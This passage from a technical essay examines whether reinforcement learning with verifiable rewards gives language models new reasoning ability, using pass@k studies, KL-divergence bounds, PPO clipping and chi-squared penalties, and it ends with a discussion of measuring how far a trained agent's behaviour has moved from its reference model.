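*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely but does not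 add new ones.

One study checked whether the base models were only guessing. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own more probable responses. This second check is weaker than it looks, because small differences per token add up over a long response. If text has a perplexity of 1.2 under the base model and 1.1 under the trained model, the log-ratio reaches 87 nats after 1,000 tokens.

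Wu and colleagues compared the models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts each. The later of two ProRL versions solved 48 problems that the base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. Chance would move some problems either way, but it would not produce so uneven a split if training had left the success rates alone. The comparisons below include the earlier ProRL version and a separate model trained with DAPO:

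| Problems | Attempts per problem | Base model solved | Trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring (ProRL) | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring (ProRL) | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs (ProRL) | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs (ProRL) | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 (ProRL) | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Minerva (DAPO) | 256 | 63.2% | 55.2% |

The improvement in graph colouring success from 12% to 96% requires an average KL divergence of at least 1.9 nats per response. Any divergence above that comes from changes the success rate does not measure, such as wording or a preference for one method over another. A model can therefore be hundreds of nats from its base model when the comparison covers the full text of its responses, but only a few nats away when it covers only whether they solve the problem.

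Other researchers found solutions that the base model did not reach. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, so they knew everything it had seen. The model had to apply rules to reduce a string of symbols to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit.

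The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into a single valid step that never appeared in its earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in ways it had rarely managed before in 1,024 attempts.

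Reinforcement learning needs some success to start from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every response in a GRPO group fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. At the running example's success rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight responses would contain a success.

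Successful methods therefore provide intermediate steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) got training started by mixing in easier versions of a task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. Its model went from solving none of the problems in a family to nearly all of them.

Cai and colleagues added worked solutions from a stronger model for 20 selected problems per round, over three rounds. Across five models, their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because the stronger model supplied some of the new reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model's reasoning can extend the range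 of problems a model solves.

The size of the model may matter too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its pass@k lead over its base model on AIME problems as k grew, but a 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. So the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can do is too strong as a general rule, although it describes many of the public models researchers have tested.

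Neither side's experiments can show that a solution has a probability as low as e⁻²⁰ under the base model. By the earlier argument about a goal missing from the baseline record, 1,024 failures show only that a trained model that always succeeds is at least 5.8 nats from the base model, and 16,384 failures would raise that lower bound to 8.6 nats. Yue and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together cover 95% of the probability at each position. A solution that needs any other token has zero probability under that procedure, so more attempts would never find it, even if the full model could produce it.

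### Limiting the ratio during training

Developers limit these ratios mainly to keep training stable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on which GRPO builds, uses the ratio ρ between the current model's probability for a token and that of the model that generated the latest responses. Yue and colleagues give the quantity that it maximises:

min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A }

The advantage A measures how much better the response was than expected, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If A is positive and ρ is already above 1 + ε, raising the token's probability further brings no benefit.

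The limit applies to each round of training, not to the total distance from the reference model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that the older model in this ratio changes as training proceeds, while the reference model usually stays fixed. With the upper limit of 1.28 used with DAPO, 37 rounds could raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to above 0.9. *Sparse but Critical* compared this setting with a limit of 1.2 on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the tighter limit, fewer tokens changed, but the largest changes were greater.

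A KL penalty limits the total distance, but a weak one may not preserve the base model's range of solutions. When Yue and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the model's pass@1 was similar to that of a model trained without the penalty, but its pass@128 was much lower. ProRL also used a penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent version. The ratio to the new reference model then reflects only later training, so an observer has to add the log-ratios from all the stages to measure the total change.

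Huang and colleagues strengthen the penalty by adding a chi-squared term, half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference model, where w = π/π_ref. The reward implied by the optimal policy becomes

r(x, y) = β(w + ln w) + a term that depends only on the prompt

With the chi-squared term, the reward has to grow in proportion to the ratio, instead of its logarithm, when the ratio is large. In the running example, a reward gap of 11.4β raised the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10 under the ordinary KL penalty. With the chi-squared term, the same gap raises it only to about 1 in 1,000, and reaching 9 in 10 would take a gap of about 9,011β. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to responses that the reference model produces often enough for the data to cover. An observer who saw that roughly tenfold rise and assumed an ordinary KL penalty would infer a gap of 2.3β instead of 11.4β.

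*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) applies the relative density ratio to preference data. An earlier method trained a model using the ratio between preferred and non-preferred responses, which often diverged. The new method compares preferred responses with a mixture of both kinds, which gives the ratio an upper limit. The paper proves that the model still converges to the true preferences as data accumulate, with tighter guarantees than before. The limit helps when training a model on known preference data, but an observer trying to infer the strength of a preference from a ratio near the limit still faces the unstable conversion described earlier.

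### Agents in environments with unknown probabilities

Some of this carries over to a language model that acts in the world, for example by operating a computer. The probability of each outcome depends on the environment, which nobody can write down. But if the trained and reference models act in the same environment, its probabilities cancel, as the game's dynamics did in the earlier comparison with a learner. The log-ratio of a recorded sequence of states x and actions u is then

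Σ ln[ π(u|x) / π_ref(u|x) ]

which requires only the two models and a record of what the agent saw and did. The calculation is not possible for animals, people, or models whose developers do not reveal the probabilities. Those cases require samples, and the 20-nat rule of thumb then becomes relevant again.

The log-ratio of a recorded sequence also doesn't measure how often the reference model would have reached the same outcome in other ways. Measuring that requires running the reference model in the environment many times, as in the pass@k experiments, and the number of runs limits what can be learned about rare outcomes.

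The reference model is also closer to the trained model than an uncontrolled system would be, so comparing the two models shows what the latest training changed but misses any objective the reference model already had. For example, if both models choose the same actions with the same probabilities and open a valve nine times in ten, the log-ratio between them is zero, even though both are steering the valve.
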